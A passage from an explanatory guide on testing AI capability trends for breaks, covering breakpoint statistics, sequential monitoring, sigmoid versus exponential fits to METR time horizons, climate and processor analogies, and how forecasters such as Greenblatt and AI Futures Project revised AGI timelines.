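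## Test whether the slope has changed

A shortfall that remains after the allowance could be a one-off drop or the start of a slower trend, and one model isn't enough to tell which. Once several more models are out, a forecaster can fit both a straight line and a line that bends, then test whether the bend improves the fit by more than chance would.

### Fitting a line that bends

Piecewise regression fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint T:

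y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)

Here y is capability and t is the date. Before T the last term is zero and the slope is b. After T the slope is b + c, so a negative c means a slowdown. If T is unknown, a computer can try many dates, fit a, b and c for each, and keep the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

Epoch AI tested for a change in slope using 17 record ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025, trying 5,000 possible dates for the change. The date that best fit the data was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Refitting the line to resampled data gave a 90% range of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the new slope to the old. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence for when it did or by how much.

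### Why a searched date needs stronger evidence

Adding a bend never makes the fit worse, even if the true trend is straight. The Chow test, which dates from 1960, checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

F = ((S₁ − S₂)/k) / (S₂/(n − m))

S₁ is the sum of squared errors for the model without a break, and S₂ is the sum for the model with one. k is the number of coefficients that change at the break, n is the number of data points, and m is the total number of coefficients in the model with the break. A large F is evidence of a break.

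The usual thresholds for F apply only if the forecaster chose the date without looking at the scores, for example because the first reasoning model came out that day. Searching for the date makes a false alarm more likely. With ten unrelated dates and a 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 40%. Tests at real candidate dates share most of their data, so the correct adjustment is harder to work out. According to the software company EViews, Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 to take the largest F over all possible dates. Donald Andrews derived thresholds for it in 1993 and corrected some of them in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (2003).

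Andrews's thresholds are much stricter. For one changing coefficient, the 1% threshold is 6.6 when the date is fixed in advance. It rises to 12.2 when the forecaster searches the middle 70% of the data, according to *Structural Breaks*, a forecasting lecture by Hansen (2012). Epoch's published measures of fit imply a statistic of about 9.2 for the April 2024 break, between the two thresholds. This comparison is rough because Andrews's thresholds weren't designed for a rising line that bends without jumping, but it suggests that the evidence for a break is good rather than overwhelming.

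Small samples make false alarms even more common, and Epoch had only 17 data points. Hansen had about 200 quarters of data when he tested a model of US economic growth for a break, and he got a p-value of 0.008 from the stricter thresholds. When he simulated data without a break to see how large the statistic could get by chance, the p-value rose to 0.106.

Hansen also recommends plotting the squared error against the candidate date. A sharp V means the data identify the date well, while a shallow curve suggests a weak break or none.

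Searches for a break usually leave out the first and last 15% of the data, because a handful of points can't determine a slope. This excludes the last few months, which forecasters most want to know about. Another of Andrews's tests measures how badly the latest results fit the old trend and compares that with every earlier run of the same length. With 17 records and a test of the last three, there are 12 earlier runs of three. If one of them fitted as badly, the p-value would be at least 8%, and the test wouldn't find a break at the 5% level.

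A slowdown now would be the second break in the ECI, after the acceleration of 2024. A method that allows only one break tends to find one of the two and miss the other. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed methods for finding several breaks. One approach is to test the whole series, split it at the first break found, and test each part separately. For AI, this means testing only the models released since 2024, which leaves even fewer data points.

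### Checking for a break as results arrive

A forecaster who repeats a 5% test after every release will eventually get a false alarm. Sequential monitoring instead uses a rule that accounts for the repeated checks. One common rule keeps a running total of new models' shortfalls from the old trend. After each model, the forecaster adds the shortfall, subtracts a small fixed amount so that ordinary scatter doesn't build up, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. The rule raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit.

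In this invented example, the trend is 14 ECI points a year until the slope suddenly halves. A new model comes out every three months, and models normally scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 2 points. The forecaster subtracts 1 point each time and sets the limit at 8. The table leaves out the scatter.

| Months since the slope halved | Shortfall from the old trend | Running total |
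|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| 9 | 5.25 | 7.50 |
| 12 | 7.00 | 13.50 |

The alarm sounds after a year. If the trend had held, this rule would have given a false alarm about once every 340 models. Lowering the limit to 4 would trigger the alarm three months earlier, but would also give a false alarm about once every 39 models. Both rates assume that the models' errors are independent and that the forecaster knows the old trend exactly.

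A one-off drop of 1.75 points would also trigger the alarm, though not until the eleventh model, so the forecaster still has to check whether the shortfalls are growing.

### A test on simulated progress

Ho and colleagues simulated an acceleration to test how quickly their method would detect it. In a typical run, they created 600 simulated models over ten years, ran each on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and added noise. Capability rose steadily until 2027 and then two, four or eight times as fast. They estimated capability from the simulated scores, fitted a line with a bend to the best models, and counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the two slopes passed a set threshold.

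When noise was moderate and all the models accelerated, the method detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

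The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated, and the method never misses a real acceleration. At the average false-alarm rate, an alarm should raise that probability only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend using it to decide what to investigate further.

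The simulations covered only accelerations, so the method's performance on slowdowns is unknown. The regression works in either direction, but a slowdown is probably harder to detect, because halving a slope of 0.55 units a year changes it by only 0.275, half as much as doubling it does. The gap from the old line and the number of new models both grow in proportion to the time t since the change, so the strength of the evidence grows roughly as the change in slope times t^1.5. Detecting a halving should therefore take about 1.6 times as long as detecting a doubling, or three to five months instead of two to three.

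Even that may be optimistic, because slower progress also leaves fewer records to fit. In the simulation, new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate, and the researchers discarded scores below 5%. If models improved more slowly under those conditions, more scores would fall below the cutoff. Ho and colleagues also tested only a sudden change. They point out that real accelerations may be more gradual, and slowdowns may be too.

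### The acceleration of April 2024

Ho and colleagues applied the method to real models and estimated a break in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the threshold of 2 they had set, so under their own rule they did not detect an acceleration. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 reduced the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

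METR's doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four, a similar speedup of 1.75 times. But Lewis argues that both measures could share a measurement error because people design benchmarks around the models that exist at the time, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

Epoch AI tried a stricter test in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data available at a given date, used each to predict the next six months, and then repeated the process from later dates. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, time horizons and a mathematics index. Reasoning models began with a jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

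On a fourth measure, based on the coding test WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in slope. Epoch warns that the other three measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well.

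The jump may explain why the estimated break came five months before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. A line that can bend but not jump has to start rising steeply before the jump to fit the scores after it. With the slopes Epoch estimated, a jump of about 3 ECI points in September would move the bend back to April. Similarly, a one-off drop can look like a fall in slope. A forecaster should also fit a line that can both jump and bend, and check whether the slope still changes.

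Epoch's comparison can't settle whether progress will level off. Five of its eight curves could only accelerate, and none had a ceiling.

### A rival curve with a ceiling

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a curve with a ceiling to METR's time horizons. They used the 15 models METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the S-shaped curve

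h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and timing. The inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and begins to flatten, came out at 6 June 2025. METR had tried a similar curve and put the inflection far in the future.

The average squared error was 27 for this sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. Their square roots give typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

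A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, because σ(0) = 1/2. METR's results, as listed by Epoch AI, give o3 a horizon of 91 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 a horizon of 110 minutes in July. Interpolating between them puts the curve at about 103 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date, so its ceiling is about 205 minutes. A sigmoid with this ceiling and inflection date that passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 162 minutes has an average squared error of about 25. Ge and colleagues report 27, which is close, so the estimate of the ceiling is probably about right.

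Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in their data, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes. The interval ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes, so that result alone didn't rule out a plateau at three and a half hours. But METR later estimated horizons of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview. Although METR had revised its tasks by then, the revision would have to have inflated those estimates by factors of about 3.5 and 4.7 to hide a plateau at that level, so the plateau is no longer plausible.

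### Why the sigmoid fitted so well

Ge and colleagues measured the sigmoid's error in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon. The table shows how much this choice of scale matters for the reconstructed sigmoid with a ceiling of 205 minutes.

| Model | METR's estimate | Reconstructed sigmoid | Squared error in minutes | Wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
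| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | under a millisecond | almost 0 | over 10,000 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 5.4 minutes | 20 seconds | 25 | 16 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 137 minutes | 127 minutes | 100 | 1.1 |

In the table, the sigmoid's largest error in minutes is for GPT-5, where it is only 7% too low. Its proportional error for GPT-2 is far larger, but adds almost nothing to the total error in minutes. Fitting in minutes therefore favours whichever curve best matches the few most recent models. On a log scale, a factor-of-two error counts equally for every model, which favours a curve that matches the whole period.

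The log scale is better for this data because the uncertainty grows with the horizon. METR's interval is 2.5 to 9.7 minutes for GPT-4 and 75 to 348 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or about a factor of two either way in both cases. Squared errors in minutes give the most weight to the horizons that METR measured least precisely.

The sigmoid also has an extra parameter. Far below its ceiling, a sigmoid is almost identical to an exponential, so with a high enough ceiling it can match any exponential. If both curves were fitted to values in minutes, the sigmoid would fit that data at least as well as the exponential, even if growth were truly exponential. Only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed inflection, so the evidence for the flattening comes from very few results.

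Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the forecasts are, rather than to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They also concede that comparing errors between curves fitted in different ways isn't fair, and that they tested the curves on the same data they used to fit them.

Anyone can refit the sigmoid with a higher ceiling after each new result, so the idea is testable only if its supporters publish a ceiling and an uncertainty range in advance.

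### A steady total can hide a stalled component

The second model in Ge and colleagues' paper has survived better, at least as an idea. It splits a model's time horizon into two components:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂r)

Here b is the base capability from pre-training and ordinary post-training, and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models that don't use it. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Each component follows its own sigmoid over time. Ge and colleagues multiply them because reasoning depends on a strong base model and makes it much more useful.

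Since the components multiply, their growth rates add, and growth in one can speed up while growth in the other stalls. In this hypothetical example, the horizon doubles every period.

| Period | Base capability | Reasoning multiplier | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 1 | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 32 minutes | 1.25 | 40 minutes |
| 4 | 40 minutes | 2 | 80 minutes |
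| 5 | 40 minutes | 4 | 160 minutes |

A breakpoint test on the last column would find no break, although base capability stopped growing after period 4. If the reasoning multiplier can't go above 5, the horizon in period 6 will be at most 200 minutes instead of 320. The forecaster would then see a sudden break whose cause began two periods earlier.

Ge and colleagues estimate that base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would do so on 6 June 2026. They conclude that progress will level off unless a new breakthrough arrives. Their projected horizon stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. That exponential doubles every seven months from 162 minutes in November 2025, so it would reach only about six hours by July 2026. METR had already estimated 16 hours or more for Mythos, so the fitted model's numerical forecast was too low even before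 the predicted plateau.

The estimate for base capability is also weakly supported. The last model without reasoning in the data is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month before the supposed inflection. Every later model uses reasoning, so its horizon gives only the product of the two components. The fit divides that product according to the assumed shapes of the curves, and different shapes could attribute more of the growth to the base. Epoch's ECI line for non-reasoning models still rises by about 6 points a year, which suggests slower growth rather than a stall.

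The errors reported for different versions of the model are also weak evidence about whether either component is levelling off. The average squared error was 204 with sigmoid components and 2,875 with exponential ones. But METR's simple exponential, a special case of the exponential version with the reasoning term set to zero, had an error of only 340. The full exponential version did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success on individual tasks and then measured its error in minutes.

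They also prove a theorem about multiplying several equally steep sigmoids whose inflections are evenly spaced. The product grows exponentially at first, then its growth rate on a log scale falls steadily as one component after another flattens, until the product levels off. The product can keep growing at a constant rate only if a new component starts contributing or an existing one speeds up. METR's trend got steeper around 2024, so if base capability was flattening then, reasoning must have more than made up for it.

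A slowdown in one component can reduce the growth rate without causing a plateau. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that horizons would stop growing tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. If growth returned to its pre-2024 rate of roughly threefold a year, the slope on a log scale would be about half as steep. This would be a trend break, but the horizon would still grow exponentially.

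### Data that would separate the components

To measure base capability directly, testers need results over several years from models without reasoning training. Switching off reasoning in a new model isn't quite enough, because reasoning training may also have improved the answers it gives without reasoning. The best comparison is between models built on the same pre-training run.

METR's results include one such pair. DeepSeek-V3 has a horizon of 18 minutes, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, has a horizon of 27 minutes. Reasoning training multiplied the horizon by about 1.5 for this pair, but the two models' intervals, 9 to 34 minutes and 13 to 51 minutes, overlap heavily. Repeating this comparison for each new generation, on the same tasks and with the same token budget, would show whether the base model's horizon, the multiplier or both had stopped growing.

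A developer could also test whether the components multiply by training an old and a new base model with both an old and a new reasoning method. Suppose the old base with the old method has a time horizon of 60 minutes. Changing only the base raises it to 90, and changing only the method raises it to 120. Changing both should then give 180 minutes if the effects multiply, or 150 if they add. METR's confidence intervals have so far been too wide to detect that difference, and only the developers have the base models needed to run the test.

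## Judge whether the shortfall is temporary and revise the forecast

Breakpoint tests can need a year or more of new models to tell a one-off drop from a slower trend, and forecasters usually have to revise their numbers sooner. In the meantime, they can check whether other companies' models also fell short, whether the missing gain returns when the tester fixes a suspected problem, and whether there is a known cause that would last.

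### Signs of masking and signs of a break

| Evidence | If something masked the progress | If the trend broke |
|---|---|---|
| Later models from several developers | They return to the old rate of progress | They fall further and further behind the old trend |
| Benchmarks with different questions, graders and software | Only those with the fault fall short | All those that measure the affected skill fall short |
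| A known mechanism | The cause is temporary or affects only the measurement | The cause is a lasting limit |
| The remainder after corrections | It is close to zero | It is well above its standard error |
| A test without the suspected mask | The missing gain returns | Most of the gain is still missing |

Several weak releases in a row are good evidence of a break in the scaling trend only if the companies don't share another cause of low scores, such as a chip shortage or a benchmark whose last unsolved questions are faulty. Similarly, two coding tests run in the same harness with the same token limit provide little more evidence than one.

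A proposed mechanism should explain when the shortfall began and how large it is. "The internet is running out of text" could explain a slowdown in any year. It becomes useful evidence if someone can show that new text ran short shortly before scores fell below the trend, and that the shortage was large enough to account for the gap.

The remainder is only as reliable as the allowance, so it is weak evidence if the forecaster broke the rules against excuses. Removing the suspected mask is usually the best check because it is an experiment. If the suspected mask is a token limit, the tester can remove it and rerun both models within days. If it is a small training run, only the developer can test this, by training a larger model, and outsiders have to wait for that model.

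### Global temperatures after 1998

Climate scientists had a similar dispute about global warming. The UN's climate panel put surface warming at 0.05 °C a decade from 1998 to 2012, less than half the rate of 0.12 °C a decade since 1951. Some people concluded that warming had stopped.

Foster and Rahmstorf (2011), in *Global temperature evolution 1979–2010*, tested three masking factors. El Niño is a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures around the world, and its opposite phase lowers them. Volcanic eruptions cool the planet by putting particles into the atmosphere, and the Sun's output also varies. Scientists measure all three separately from global temperature, so the researchers could fit

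temperature = a + bt + c₁E + c₂V + c₃S

where t is the date, E, V and S are the strengths of the three factors, and b is the underlying rate of warming. They also allowed for delays. El Niño affected temperatures two to five months later, and volcanic particles five to seven.

In NASA's record, El Niño and La Niña moved global temperature across a range of 0.39 °C, which is about 23 years of warming at the underlying rate. An exceptionally strong El Niño raised temperatures in 1998, so a trend measured from that year starts too high. Removing the three effects barely changed NASA's warming rate for the whole period, from 0.167 to 0.171 °C a decade, but it cut the standard error from 0.025 to 0.016. Foster and Rahmstorf also calculated the rate up to 2010 from every starting year between 1979 and 2005, and found no sign that warming had changed pace.

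They had estimated the size of each effect from 32 years of data, so they had little freedom to choose corrections that would explain away the years after 1998. Using other measures of El Niño, volcanic particles and solar activity produced similar results. However, the method assumes that warming followed a straight line. The Sun's output was also moderately correlated with time (−0.47), so the regression could have attributed part of a real slowdown to the Sun.

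In 2015, Thomas Karl and colleagues at NOAA, a US agency that keeps one of the main temperature records, found that a change in instruments had created a false cooling. Buoys had gradually been replacing ships as the source of sea temperatures, and the buoys read about 0.12 °C lower. Correcting this and some smaller problems raised the estimated warming rate for 1998 to 2012 from 0.039 to 0.086 °C a decade. Someone forecasting AI benchmark scores would make the same mistake by switching partway through a trend to a harness that produces lower scores.

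The same year, Niamh Cahill, Stefan Rahmstorf and Andrew Parnell searched the main temperature records for changes in slope and found none after the 1970s. But in 2016 John Fyfe and colleagues argued that the slowdown was real. Karl's group had compared recent warming with the period from 1950 to 1999, which includes two decades of very little warming. The surface warmed more slowly in the early 2000s than it did from 1972 to 2001, and more slowly than climate models predicted.

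These findings are compatible. The Pacific did hold surface temperatures down for some years, much as a small training run produces a weaker model, while greenhouse gases kept warming the planet at the old rate. A forecast for the next three years therefore had to account for the Pacific, but one for 2050 needed the underlying rate. Global temperature then set records in 2014, 2015 and 2016, although a strong El Niño contributed to the last two.

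### Processor speeds after 2004

Processor clock speeds, which AI Snake Oil used as a warning about trend lines, are an example of a real break. Intel's clock speeds rose from 33 MHz in 1990 to 3.8 GHz in late 2004, doubling about every two years. At that rate they would have reached about 90 GHz by mid-2014, but the Core i7-4790K, which Intel released then, reached 4.4 GHz.

Heat caused the break. The power a chip uses to switch its transistors is roughly

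P = nCV²f

where n is the number of transistors, C is the capacitance of each one (the charge it takes per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and its voltage together. If both fall to 70%, C also falls to 70%, and the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses about half as much power (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4), and twice as many fit into the same area, so the chip gets faster without getting hotter.

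By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak too much current when they are switched off. At a fixed voltage, a smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, so doubling the number of transistors on a chip would double the heat. Manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds but kept adding transistors. The 3.8 GHz chip of 2004 had 125 million, and the Core i7-4790K had 1.4 billion. Intel used some of the additional transistors to put four processors on one chip.

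A break can therefore be permanent and still affect only one measure. A forecaster who waited for every measure to slow would have missed the break in clock speed. Using clock speed to measure all computing progress would have led to forecasts that were far too low for chips that do many calculations at once. Likewise, the returns to pre-training could fall permanently while reasoning training kept raising the ECI.

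In both cases, the length of the slowdown was a poor guide to whether it would last. Warming looked slow for more than a decade, but Cahill and colleagues detected no break in the trend. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz chip in 2004, when clock speeds had hardly fallen behind their trend. The mechanism was more useful, because El Niño comes and goes, whereas engineers had no prospect of a transistor that didn't leak current.

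Removing the suspected cause can also be misleading, because the fix may be partial or impractical. Enthusiasts have run processors at more than 8 GHz by cooling them with liquid nitrogen, which confirms that heat was a limit. But this recovers only about one doubling of clock speed, and nobody can run an office computer that way. If a model catches up with its trend only at a token budget that no customer would pay for, a forecast of practical use should not count the recovery in full.

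### Turning a remainder into a probability

Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision:

odds of a break after the result = odds before × P(result if the trend broke) / P(result if it didn't)

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A forecaster starts with a 10% chance that the trend has broken. A new model then leaves a remainder of more than one standard error, a result with a probability of 0.5 after a break and 0.15 otherwise. The chance of a break rises to

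(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 27%

The 0.15 is close to what chance alone would produce, since a normally distributed error exceeds one standard error in a given direction about 16% of the time. The 0.5 is correct if a break reduces the gain by exactly one standard error. Neither figure allows for a masking factor the forecaster has overlooked. If the possibility of one raises 0.15 to 0.25, the probability of a break falls from 27% to 18%. The result also depends on the starting probability. With the original figures, a forecaster who began at 5% would end at 15%, and one who began at 20% would end at 45%.

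If the next model also leaves a remainder and the two results are independent, the chance of a break in the trend rises to 55%. But a hidden fault that held down the first model may also affect the second, which would make another remainder more likely even if the trend is intact.

| Chance of a second remainder if the trend held | Chance of a break after both |
|---|---|
| 0.15 (independent results) | 55% |
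| 0.30 (some risk of a shared mask) | 38% |
| 0.50 (a shared mask is likely) | 27% |

In the bottom row, the second remainder adds no evidence of a break, because it is as likely without a break as with one. Results can also be linked after a break, because a break large enough to show up in one model will probably show up in the next. If that raises the chance of a second remainder from 0.5 to 0.7, the bottom row becomes 34%. Testing the second model on different benchmarks and in another harness makes a shared mask less likely and moves the estimate towards the one in the top row.

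Models that meet the trend are also evidence. If the second model has no unexplained shortfall, a result with a probability of 0.5 if the trend has broken and 0.85 if it hasn't, the chance of a break falls from 27% to 18%. Forecasters who revise only after disappointing results will drift towards predicting a break even when the trend holds.

An experiment can provide more evidence than another release. Suppose raising the token limit would restore most of the missing gain 60% of the time if the trend held, but only 10% of the time if it had broken. If the chance of a break started at 27%, a recovery would reduce it to 6%, and a failure to recover would raise it to 45%.

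The forecaster then has to work out how the probability of a break affects the forecast date. Suppose a milestone is 28 ECI points away, the old trend is 14 points a year, and a break would halve that rate. Reaching the milestone would take two years on the old trend and four years after a break.

| Chance of a break | Average wait | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 2 years |
| 27% | 2.5 years | 2 years |
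| 55% | 3.1 years | 4 years |

The median stays the same at a probability of 27% but doubles once the probability passes 50%. Realistic uncertainty about both slopes would make the median change more smoothly, but it would still be a poor summary. Publishing the two dates with their probabilities is more informative.

### Greenblatt's revision in August 2025

Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a revision of this kind after GPT-5 came out. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he writes that he had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, driven by much more reinforcement learning and successful large training runs. With progress that fast, models might have reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. METR measured 137 minutes for GPT-5, which is 1.8 doublings short of eight hours, or about eight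 months at that year's pace.

Progress was nevertheless faster than the historical trend. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. He noted that the data were also consistent with a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by growth near the old rate.

He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. The first change roughly halves the odds, so he treated the year's results as about half as likely if automation arrives by 2029 as if it doesn't. The smaller change for 2033 makes sense because only the early dates depended on unusually fast progress. He even counted 2025 as evidence against an early plateau.

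A forecaster can revise a forecast downwards even after a year that beat the trend, if they had given some weight to an even better year. Greenblatt had ruled out some of the scenarios in which the trend would get much steeper, but he had not found a break in the trend.

In a short social media post, Greenblatt wrote that he had revised his forecast because GPT-5 was slightly below trend and he had not seen fast progress in 2025. A reader asked whether he was overreacting to one model, since OpenAI might have wanted GPT-5 to be cheap to run, to put pressure on Anthropic's prices, or to avoid alarming the public. Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's comment thread that most of the revision came from the year as a whole and that GPT-5 had only prompted him to write it up.

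He reversed the revision within a year. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, slightly above his original estimate. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten his expectations. He considered that only modest evidence, because some models are bound to be large jumps, but Opus 4.6 then beat his expectations too.

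Those gains were uneven. On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he thought the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be four times longer. He found that the models' judgement was improving much more slowly. A forecaster who applied the breadth test to good news as strictly as to bad would have raised the forecast for easily checked programming more than the forecast for research as a whole.

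### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI might advance to superintelligence. The scenario included many numbers that people could check later. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave each measure a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. It put the overall pace at about 0.65.

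They used the slower pace to revise the forecast dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, those 21 months become 32, so the process would start in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. They also expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly than before, so they moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

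The overall pace hides large differences between measures, and some of the worst results may reflect mistakes in the forecast or the benchmark:

| Measure | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| 80% coding time horizon | pace of 1 | 1.04, or 0.66 against the graph first published |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
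| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The SWE-bench prediction is above the benchmark's implied ceiling, and its pace depends heavily on the starting score. AI Futures Project started from 72%, so the actual gain was 19% of the predicted gain. Starting from Staley's 64% for April 2025, it would be 50%. The time horizon has two pace figures because the original graph contained an error. Progress matched the central forecast that the group's model had actually produced.

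The estimate of how much AI speeds up software research was also behind schedule. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project explained that its starting estimate in early 2025 had been too high, because METR had not yet published its trial in which developers worked more slowly with AI tools. By late 2025, the estimated speed-up was about the same as the group's original estimate for the start of the year, so comparing the two can hide real progress.

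Other forecasters had similar results for 2025. Respondents to a survey that AI Futures Project cites predicted a top SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of the year, when the actual best was 81%, but underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence were also somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. That pattern doesn't suggest a general slowdown, although revenue can also rise because more customers discover what existing models can do.

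Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that the overestimates give forecasters as a group little reason to change their views. Individuals might need to change theirs, depending on why they hold them. Someone who expects human-level AI soon because benchmark scores rise quickly should revise that forecast when scores fall short, but someone who expects it late because benchmarks are weak evidence of real ability learns much less from the shortfall.

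### From 65% to 75%, and then ahead of schedule

By April 2026, the same group had moved its dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. After new METR results, they had shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

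Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and also lowered the 80% horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his revision. A record of forecasts should list such changes separately from changes in the estimated trend, because they reflect a new view of what the milestone requires.

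AI Futures Project's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of *AI 2027*'s. Kokotajlo used 75%, at which the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't prove that AI had caught up. The group had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those about mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had turned out badly. It had also started to grade the speed-up from public models separately from the speed-up inside companies. To measure the change in pace, the group would have to grade the same predictions by the same method on both dates.

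The group also relied less on time horizons and added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. In the simplest version of the coding method, Kokotajlo assumed that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the speedup multiplier minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make engineers 20 times as fast. That difference has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

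All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs. AI Futures Project admits that these people may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set some of his own input values. Brendan Halstead, the third author, distrusted the model's narrow range and lowered its estimated chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

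The forecast dates also rest on an explicit assumption that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. A deliberate pause could therefore delay the milestone without showing that the technical forecast was wrong. Anyone grading the forecast would need to subtract the delay caused by the pause, as they would the effect of a masking factor.

Three months later they made a much larger revision, in response to METR's report on Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. In August, Kokotajlo had given an even chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", good enough for a company to replace all its human researchers, would arrive before 2029. Now all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

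METR's finding meets some of the criteria for a lasting change, since it covers several models over about a year and has a plausible mechanism. But it concerns only one company, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who shares METR's concerns, also called for far more concrete evidence. The revision might be right, but it rests heavily on a single report. It also assumes that benchmarks represent research ability. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes this, using data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI in their own work.

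## A current dispute over AI on real research work

The Epoch Capabilities Index was still slightly ahead of its trend in September 2026, but Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, argues that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do on real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compares projections based on METR's time horizons with records of how researchers at OpenAI and Google use AI agents. He claims that the agents reliably complete only very short tasks and fall further behind the projections every month. Two months earlier, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) had argued that AI's self-improvement was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He admitted that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

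### How Naam gets a gap of 33 times

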